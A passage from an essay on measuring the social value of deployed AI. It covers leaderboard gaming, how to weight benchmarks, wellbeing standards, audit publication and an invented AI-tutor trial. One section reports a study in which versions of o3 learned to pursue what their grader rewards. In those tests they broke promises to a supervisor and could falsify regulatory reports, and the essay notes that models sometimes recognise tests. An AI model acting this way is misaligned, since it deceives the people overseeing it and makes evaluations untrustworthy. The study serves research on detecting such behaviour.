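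Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Developers see private results first and can withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions | No fixed number, only the system's capacity |
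| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Roughly equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena also changed its rules. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. LMArena had originally promised this only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. A developer that publishes a score before releasing its model must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that both rules were in place by April.

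These rules deal fairly well with luck and swapped models, but they still let a developer choose whichever version voters like best. LMArena considers this good because it helps companies find their best model. But the version people prefer in a short exchange isn't always the one that serves them best. OpenAI's test users, for example, liked the flattering GPT-4o.

Even if every score were published, developers could still benefit from luck. Hays and colleagues proved that a developer can gain by openly entering copies of the same model, since each copy has its own chance of a lucky score. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters a model and a copy, and ranks the original first. If the original gets 1052 and the copy 1069, both receive 1052. If the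 scores are the other way round, the original keeps its 1069. Either way, the company's best score is what the original would have earned alone, apart from the copy's small effects on other models' scores. The proposal has worked in simulations based on Arena's data, but it doesn't stop developers from tuning models to win votes.

### Setting weights when a developer will respond

When developers compete on an index, its weights influence what they spend money on. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) work out which weights would do the most good once a developer responds to them. In their model, a designer publishes a score made from several benchmark items, and a lab tries to raise it.

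| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The lab's effort on each activity, such as collecting training examples |
| A | How much each activity raises each item |
| C | What the activities cost |
| y | The results on the items |
| Σ | How much the results vary by chance |
| v | The weight of each item in the published score |
| w | The value to society of a gain on each item |
| r | How strongly the lab dislikes risk |

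In the formulas, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns so that it can multiply another, and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing.

1. The designer publishes the weights v, so the lab's score is vᵀy.
2. The lab chooses its effort. Its results are y = Aa plus chance variation, and its costs are ½aᵀCa, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The lab does best with a = C⁻¹Aᵀv, which means that it works hardest on whatever raises heavily weighted items cheaply.
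3. The expected results are therefore Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. M measures how far the results move when the weights change.
4. The designer wants the largest value of wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r(vᵀΣv). The first term is the benefit to society, the second is the cost of the lab's effort, and the third is the cost of the risk that the lab takes when its results depend partly on chance.
5. The best weights are v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

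Equal weights can do damage at step 2. Suppose a chatbot's score depends half on how pleased its users are and half on how much they learn, and that user satisfaction is four times as easy to improve as learning. If no activity helps with both, the lab will spend 80 percent of its money on pleasing users. If society cares only about learning, that 80 percent is wasted.

With a single item, the formula becomes

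v = xw ÷ (x + rs)

where x is how easily effort improves the item and s is its chance variation. Suppose the item is whether pupils can still solve problems unaided a year later. This is vital, so w = 1, and effort improves it reasonably well, so x = 1. But the measure is noisy, and rs = 4. The best weight is then 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. If better measurement cuts rs to 0.25, the best weight rises to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. The expected improvement is x times v, so it also rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although nobody has changed their mind about how much learning matters.

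In this model, giving such an important outcome its full weight of 1 despite the noise would produce a net loss of 1.5, because the benefit would be 1 but the losses from effort and risk would be 0.5 and 2. It would be better to measure the outcome more precisely, though that can be expensive. If all the noise came from testing too few pupils, cutting rs from 4 to 0.25 would require testing 16 times as many.

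The advice to give noisy outcomes less weight depends on there being only one lab. Haupt and colleagues also consider two labs competing for a prize. The formula has the same form, but a number that depends on the size of the prize replaces r. If the prize is large enough relative to the noise, this number is negative, and noisy outcomes should get more weight. This is because a very large prize makes the labs spend too much, and noise weakens that incentive. The race between leading AI companies may be closer to this case.

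The model also counts every rise in an item as a real gain, so a lab that memorised the answers would appear to have created as much value as one that taught pupils more. The formula can help with misdirected effort, but it does not protect against cheating.

### What the audit of benchmark items found

Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, ease of improvement and noise for the questions in OLMES, a collection of standard tests for language models. They did not calculate the best weights.

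The measure of value came from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model matched each test question to the kinds of work that seemed most relevant. Weighted by relevance, only 6 percent of the matches were to work where people welcomed AI whether it replaced or assisted them, and more than a quarter were to work where they wanted little or no AI. Mathematics did especially badly. For each of the 52 mathematics questions compared, at least one general-knowledge question did as well or better on both measures of workers' preferences, and better on one.

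To measure how easily performance could be improved, the researchers compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of training. Showing the model example answers was the most efficient way to improve performance on half of the questions, while more general training on text was most efficient for only 14 percent. The second group typically took 29 times the resources to improve, so equal weights would encourage labs to concentrate on the first. To estimate noise, the researchers used a model that others had trained several times from different random starting points. Results varied most on tests whose wrong answers were designed to be plausible.

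This audit defines welfare only as workers' preferences. It leaves out students, patients, scientists and customers, and students or scientists might well have ranked mathematics near the top. How the questions match kinds of work is also uncertain, since two people who tried matching them agreed only moderately. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the costs and noise may not carry over to larger models.

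### When the model pursues the score

Hospital managers could alter waiting times to meet a target, but their patients' illnesses did not respond to the target. An AI system can itself respond to how people score it.

During reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's answers. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what is intended, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model is hard to tell apart from one that learned what the developer intended, because both behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

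Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what the grader rewards from what the developer wants by making the two conflict. They made two copies of OpenAI's o3 model from each of several stages of its training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at all costs. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so the models could not simply imitate what they read.

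Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

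The late version therefore followed the grader's supposed preferences much more closely than the early one did. Its 87 percent rate of breaking the promise was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the main effect came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, company leaders and EU law changed much less. But the results varied, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets.

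To check the method, the researchers built models that were each trained to please one target: the grader, users or company leaders. The method identified the right target in most cases, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets. The researchers attribute this to weak training, but it could also mean that the method exaggerates the grader's influence. Such a bias would not easily explain why that influence grew between the early and late versions of o3.

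The study used unfinished versions of o3 without safety training, so it can't show how often released models behave this way. But it is good evidence that training for high scores can lead a model to prioritise what its grader rewards over what its developer wants. Such a model may score well on an honesty test only because it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. Training it to fix the failures that testers find might only teach it what they check. Models also sometimes show signs of recognising a test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

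The same could happen with measures of social benefit. If a developer rewards a chatbot based on its users' ratings of their life satisfaction, the chatbot could learn to help them, or to persuade them to give higher ratings.

### Which defences still work

Audits can still help detect developers gaming their scores, because an auditor can check how many versions a company tested and whether it released the one that earned the score. But an audit of the records would not reveal reward-seeking by a model, because a transcript of honest behavior is accurate whatever the model's reason for behaving honestly.

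Independently funded testing likewise removes a conflict of interest, but it does not change the behaviour of a model that responds to any grader. Branford and Kraft describe one such conflict, in which OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, kept the funding secret until then, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft do not show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no good way to check.

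Surprise inspections work less well for AI models than for hospitals. A hospital needs time and money to change how it works for an inspection, while a model can behave differently from one conversation to the next. Secret questions stop a developer from training on the answers, but they are not enough if the test still looks like a test. Evidence from ordinary use is better, provided that users' privacy is protected. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records one attempt to gather such evidence, an Alignment Index launched in October 2026, which checks people's real sessions with AI agents for unauthorised actions and false claims of success.

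In the changelog, Arena also follows a good practice from official statistics by announcing changes of method and recalculating old figures. One of its scores measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that got everything right earned none. A developer that had trained for this score could therefore have gained by making its model less accurate at first. Arena changed the score in September 2026 and explained why.

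The most valuable defence is still to keep at least one good measure out of the rewards, but the rule is stricter with AI because the developer must neither train on the measure nor use it to choose between versions. A company that tries 27 versions and releases the one with the best wellbeing score has rewarded that score, even if it didn't train any of them on it. OpenAI's expert testers came close to being a separate check in April 2025, but the company gave more weight to users' approval, which it had already used in training.

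It also helps to measure people when the AI system can't influence the result, as in a supervised exam taken without it. Satellite records are useful for checking economic growth figures for the same reason.

The method Højmark and colleagues used has no equivalent in official statistics, because nobody can make two copies of a hospital, give their staff different beliefs about what inspectors reward, and compare how they treat patients. This kind of comparison is possible with a model, but only for someone who can retrain it. For the leading commercial models, that usually means the developer or a tester to whom the developer has given access.

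## What would a usable set of measures for deployed AI look like?

A usable measure of AI's social value needs a clear concept, so that people know what a higher number means. It also needs a counterfactual, so that it counts only what AI changed. It has to stay informative once someone stands to gain from the result, and someone has to be willing to change their decisions because of it. Several groups have proposed ways to judge deployed AI by wellbeing or social benefit, but none fully meets all four requirements.

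### The IEEE's wellbeing standard

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, published IEEE 7010 in 2020 for organisations that build, buy or use AI. It is a voluntary "recommended practice", stronger than a guide but weaker than a full standard. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write it, describe its five activities in their paper *IEEE 7010*.

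1. The organisation works out what its system is for, who will use it and who else it might affect, and interviews some of these people. A company that sells AI to schools should talk to pupils, teachers and parents.
2. It chooses indicators from twelve domains, such as health, work, community and satisfaction with life, and puts them on a dashboard. It records where each indicator came from and why it chose it.
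3. It collects data before people start using the system and repeatedly afterwards, from those affected and from a statistically similar population.
4. It analyses the changes and uses them to improve the system.
5. It repeats the process and refines the indicators.

The third activity is the best part because it requires a comparison group. People who resemble the users in the recorded data may still differ from them in other ways, and Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to link a change to a particular product.

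The fourth activity is the weakest. The standard leaves most of the response to the organisation, because the right response depends on the product. A company could therefore follow every step, find that its product makes people lonelier, and keep selling it unchanged. The company also chooses the indicators and collects the data itself. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, warned that metrics encourage gaming. They proposed a testing system that governments and civil society groups would share with developers.

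There is little sign that IEEE 7010 has changed any products. Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there were no examples of its use yet. IEEE (2020) lists it as an active standard, but this means only that it has not been withdrawn. The IEEE also started a follow-up project to apply it to companies' environmental and social goals, again without setting any metrics. A related standard on ethical design, IEEE 7000, has at least one named user. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* describes how msg Plaut, an Austrian consultancy, applied it to an education technology project. A company can finish most of the work for IEEE 7000 before release, but following IEEE 7010 means collecting data for as long as people use the product.

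### Return on flourishing

A proposal from August 2026 is more definite about what should follow from a bad result. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They combine surveys with data that organisations already hold, such as sickness absence, because surveys alone are too slow and expensive for most companies. They then define

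return on flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources spent

where flourishing is a weighted sum of the six dimensions.

In its basic form, the change is the later score minus the earlier one, which would credit an AI system with any improvement that happened to coincide with it. The rules for using the formula correct this. An organisation should normally expand an AI system only if:

- the return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise;
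- no important dimension falls below a limit agreed in advance;
- no group of people suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods;
- the system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

Ruan and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers have less autonomy, feel less secure and find less meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the rules, the company would have to redesign the jobs and test them again before going further.

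The limits on losses are a good idea because they stop a large gain in output from hiding a serious harm. The ratio is less useful. Suppose one programme raises flourishing by 1 point for $10 a person and another raises it by 5 points for $100. The first has twice the return per dollar, but a government that can afford the second may reasonably prefer its larger gain. The weights are also untested, and Ruan and colleagues say nobody has tried the framework in the field.

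They also suggest that AI systems optimise for flourishing alongside profit or efficiency, though they don't consider the measure ready for this. A developer that did this could no longer use the measure as an independent check, because the system might learn to raise the score without improving anyone's life, just as reward-seeking models learn to satisfy their graders.

A simpler approach is to score what models say. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues cite, rated 28 models' answers on seven dimensions and combined the ratings with a geometric mean, so that a low score on one dimension would pull down the total. The models did particularly badly on faith, character and meaning. But the benchmark measures outputs, such as good advice about friendship, rather than outcomes, such as whether the user has more friends a year later.

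### A scorecard for companies and a rubric for countries

The Prosocial AI Index is a 16-cell grid for companies. Its proponent, Cornelia Walther of the Wharton business school, asks whether a system is tailored, trained, tested and targeted well, and applies each question to purpose, people, prosperity and planet. Companies could use the grid to assess a system before buying it, review it every quarter, discuss it across departments or design a new one. Walther argues that reviewing the cell for testing and people would have caught an American health care algorithm that underserved Black patients for years.

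That is plausible, because a prompt to look for a problem can be valuable. But Walther also claims that 16 cells are far harder to game than a single score. That depends on who fills them in, because a company that scores itself can inflate all 16. The grid also has no comparison group, so its "people" column cannot show whether people are better off than they would have been without the AI.

A country's laws can also require impact measurement. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to score a country's AI policies from 1 to 5. One item is whether the policies include ways to measure AI's impact on society. A country gets 1 if it has none, 3 if it proposes some metrics, and 5 if it has a comprehensive framework that covers both benefits and harms.

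The item carries little weight. It is one of three under societal benefit, which is one of five criteria in one of five equal categories, so it counts for

1/5 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1.3 percent

of the total. A country that measured nothing would score only about 0.05 points lower than one with a full framework, if their other scores were equal. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend looking at the separate results before the total, which would make the gap visible. Their method judges only what policies promise on paper, and they have not yet applied it to any country's complete set of policies.

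| Proposal | Clear concept? | Counterfactual? | Hard to game? | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 | Broad, with twelve domains | Yes, a similar population | No, the organisation runs it | Left to the organisation |
| Return on flourishing | Six dimensions, untested weights | Yes | Partly, through limits on losses | Whether to expand a system |
| Prosocial AI Index | Sixteen broad questions | No | No, if companies score themselves | Whether to buy or redesign a system |
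| National rubric | Clear, but about policy texts | No | Partly, through cited evidence and independent scorers | None directly |

In theory, return on flourishing comes closest to a usable set of measures. But its rules leave the most important choices open, since someone still has to decide which losses are unacceptable.

### Who should choose the goals?

In the 1870s, the first directors of the Massachusetts labour statistics bureau, Henry Oliver and George McNeill, chose the bureau's goal themselves and said so. They had no method that could prove employers underpaid workers, but anyone who read their reports knew what they wanted.

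Their successor, Carroll Wright, presented himself as a neutral technician. Cobb and Rixford call his impartiality "more apparent than real", because he knew that his approach would stand in the way of larger changes. He became the first US Commissioner of Labor because of his reputation for fairness, and held the post for twenty years. An AI company that publishes figures on tasks completed and hours saved is in a similar position. The figures are accurate, but somebody decided to count hours saved and leave out jobs lost.

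Both versions of the bureau let the people who produced the numbers decide what the numbers were for. The British statistical office separated these roles more clearly by consulting the public before choosing its wellbeing measures. Its programme therefore had a better claim to represent the country's views than Oliver or Wright had. But a consultation can show that people care about education without settling whether to measure exam results, curiosity or confidence.

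Cobb and Rixford warn against requiring everyone to agree on the measures, because groups that insist on consensus usually end up with indicators that "do little to challenge prevailing practices". They contrast such groups with a Silicon Valley project that took advice from the community without requiring agreement, and reported that wages had fallen for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. Researchers in Pittsburgh who were not trying to build a consensus found large economic gaps between Black and white residents, and published a separate report on them. Two or three favourable cases can't establish a rule, but it is plausible that people with a veto would use it to block indicators that embarrass them.

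A committee of developers, officials, unions and parents could quickly agree to measure user satisfaction with an AI product, but would have more trouble agreeing to measure whether it widens the gap between rich and poor pupils. One solution is to let the public or its elected representatives set the goals, then let each affected group add one measure that the others can't remove. Limiting each group to one would keep the list short.

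### Who should produce the numbers?

No single kind of organisation has good access to data, independence and speed.

| Producer | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics offices | Surveys and official records, including for people who don't use AI, but rarely product data | Independent of AI companies, less so of governments | Months to years |
| AI companies | Full records of use, and the power to give features to random users | Poor, since they gain from good results | Days |
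| Independent evaluators | Whatever the company or government lets them see | Good, if someone else pays and they can publish | Weeks to months |
| International bodies | Comparable figures from many countries | Depends on the member states that fund them | Often years |

These strengths complement each other fairly well. A company can supply records of use and let outsiders randomly choose who gets a product first. A statistics office or exam board can measure what happens to people, and an independent evaluator can compare those who got the product first with those who had to wait. International bodies are most useful for making results comparable across countries. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which the American aid agency USAID began funding in 1984, did this for public health in about ninety countries.

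Independent evaluation is of little use if the evaluator can't publish the results. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe three audits that their organisation, Eticas, carried out in Latin America. Only one became public, an audit of a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will get worse. The audit found that the system tended to underestimate the risk for younger women.

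One of the two unpublished audits examined a government model that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The model used entry into a programme that separates children from their families as its sign of harm. Eticas found that this sign was chosen because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, so the model identified children who resembled the agency's past cases. Its headline score of 0.94 measured how well it ranked children by risk, but at the alert threshold it caught only 73 percent of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data had included none.

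Eticas delivered this report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The same happened to its audit of a system that matched job seekers to vacancies. The public therefore can't check Eticas's account against the reports, and Eticas, as an auditor, has an interest in more auditing. Even so, when a government withholds such findings, caseworkers go on trusting a number they should doubt.

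Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in a decade. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new government AI safety institutes won't fill this gap, because the institutes focus on the risks of the most advanced models and have no mandate to follow systems already in use.

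One proposed remedy is for whoever pays for an AI system to require an independent evaluation and to ensure by contract, before anyone knows the results, that they will be published. Medicine offers some support for this. In 2005, medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 percent before registration became mandatory to 8 percent afterwards. Other changes in research may explain part of that drop, but we would expect a drop if researchers had been choosing their best result after seeing the data.

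A duty to publish also needs enforcement. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to publish yearly bias audits, but fewer than 5 percent of those covered did so. Once research funders made grant payments depend on following their rules for making work public, over 80 percent of researchers complied.

### An illustration: an AI tutor in public schools

The following case is invented, including all the figures. A city with 150 secondary schools is considering an AI mathematics tutor for its 13-year-olds.

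After a public consultation, the elected school board sets the goal that pupils should be able to solve mathematics problems on their own and that the gap between poorer and better-off pupils should not grow.

The outcome measure is a supervised test that pupils take without AI at the end of the year. It is scored out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A smaller sample takes another test a year later to see whether the learning lasts. Teachers add a measure of how often pupils ask another person for help. Parents add a measure of the time they spend with their children, which Havrda and Rakova identify as at risk in their example of an imaginary AI assistant for families.

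**The comparison group.** A lottery gives 75 schools the tutor in September. The other 75 teach as usual and wait at least a year. Pupils in both groups can still use chatbots at home, so the study measures the effect of this tutor, not of AI in general. If each school tests 100 pupils and a tenth of the variation in scores is between schools, the study can reliably detect an average difference of about 3 points. Testing twice as many pupils in each school would hardly help, because pupils in the same school share teachers and surroundings.

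**Results by pupil group.** The city publishes separate results for pupils from low-income families, who make up 40 percent of the total.

| Pupils | With the tutor | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| Low-income | 49 | 48 | +1 |
| All | 59.2 | 55.2 | +4 |

The gap between the two groups has grown from 12 points to 17, even though the average gain looks good. Both groups' practice scores in the app rose by 15 points, so a city that relied on the company's figures would have concluded that the tutor helped both groups equally.

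A usable set of measures includes a check that the company making the AI tutor does not control. The exam board writes new questions each year, and the company never sees them in advance. Outside teachers also ask a random sample of pupils to explain how they solved a problem. The company's payment does not depend on these interviews, and the company may not use them to train the tutor or to choose between versions. The contract sets the date when the evaluator will publish everything, whatever the results.

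**The result that would trigger a change.** The board adopts three rules before the study starts:

- The tutor goes to more schools only if the average gain is at least 3 points and the gap grows by no more than 2.
- If the gap grows by more than 2 points, no new schools get the tutor until a revised version has been through another year of testing.
- If either group scores at least 3 points lower than similar pupils without the tutor, schools stop using it.

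The average gain passes but the gap does not, so the expansion pauses. The board can now use the company's records to look for the reason. They might show that low-income pupils mostly used the tutor late at night on a phone, or that they asked it for answers more often. The schools could then try supervised sessions during the day. The other 75 schools are still waiting, so the board can use them again for comparison.

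**When to retire the measure.** After five years, the test is no longer used to make decisions unless the board votes to renew it. The board retires it sooner if scores keep rising while pupils get worse at explaining their answers, which would suggest that schools or the company had learned to teach to the test. The board also ends the comparison if the waiting schools start using similar tutors, because the difference between the groups would then be a poor measure of the tutors' effect.

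This design would cost more than counting logins. The city could also give a third group of schools human tutoring of equal cost, to see whether that achieves more.

### Too late or too narrow

The strongest objection to these measures is that the results arrive too late. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that wellbeing changes slowly, while developers optimise AI systems quickly. If the company replaces its model every four months, the tutor that pupils used in September will be three versions old by the following September, and the board will be judging a product that no longer exists.

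But the board is deciding whether to put AI tutors in its schools for several years, not which version to use, so it can wait a year for evidence. Pupils' responses to a tutor may also change less than the model does.

Faster measures can help if the board treats good and bad results differently. Schools could give a short supervised quiz every six weeks. The board would pause the tutor after a bad result but would need more than a good result to expand it, since a mistaken pause would deprive pupils of the tutor for a few weeks, while a mistaken expansion could affect every pupil in the city. The lottery also limits the damage, because half the schools don't have the tutor yet. Neither the quizzes nor the lottery would catch a harm that takes ten years to appear, such as adults giving up on hard problems because they never had to struggle with one at school.

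The objection that measures narrow the goal is harder to answer. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* says that measuring clicks produced platforms that are very good at keeping people hooked. It also argues that pupils can do well on standardised tests without learning to think critically. In the invented city, schools might drop projects and discussion to make time for what the test covers.

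Refusing to measure learning would not protect the wider goal, because schools would then be judged on the hours of use and practice scores that the company would still report. The Gradient's essay suggests that AI tutors could assess pupils' thinking more fully by questioning them as a good teacher does. That might work, but if the same company supplies both the tutor and the examiner, it again controls the check on its own product. Interviews by outside teachers avoid this problem, though they are slower and cover fewer pupils.

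According to the essay, communities will never all agree on what education is for, and each should be able to adapt AI to its own aims. A city that cares most about belonging could make that its main outcome, though its results would be harder to compare with other cities'. Whatever it chooses, the board should publish a list of unmeasured goals alongside the test results. The list won't stop a head teacher from cutting music to make time for fractions, but it gives parents a reason to ask about the cut.
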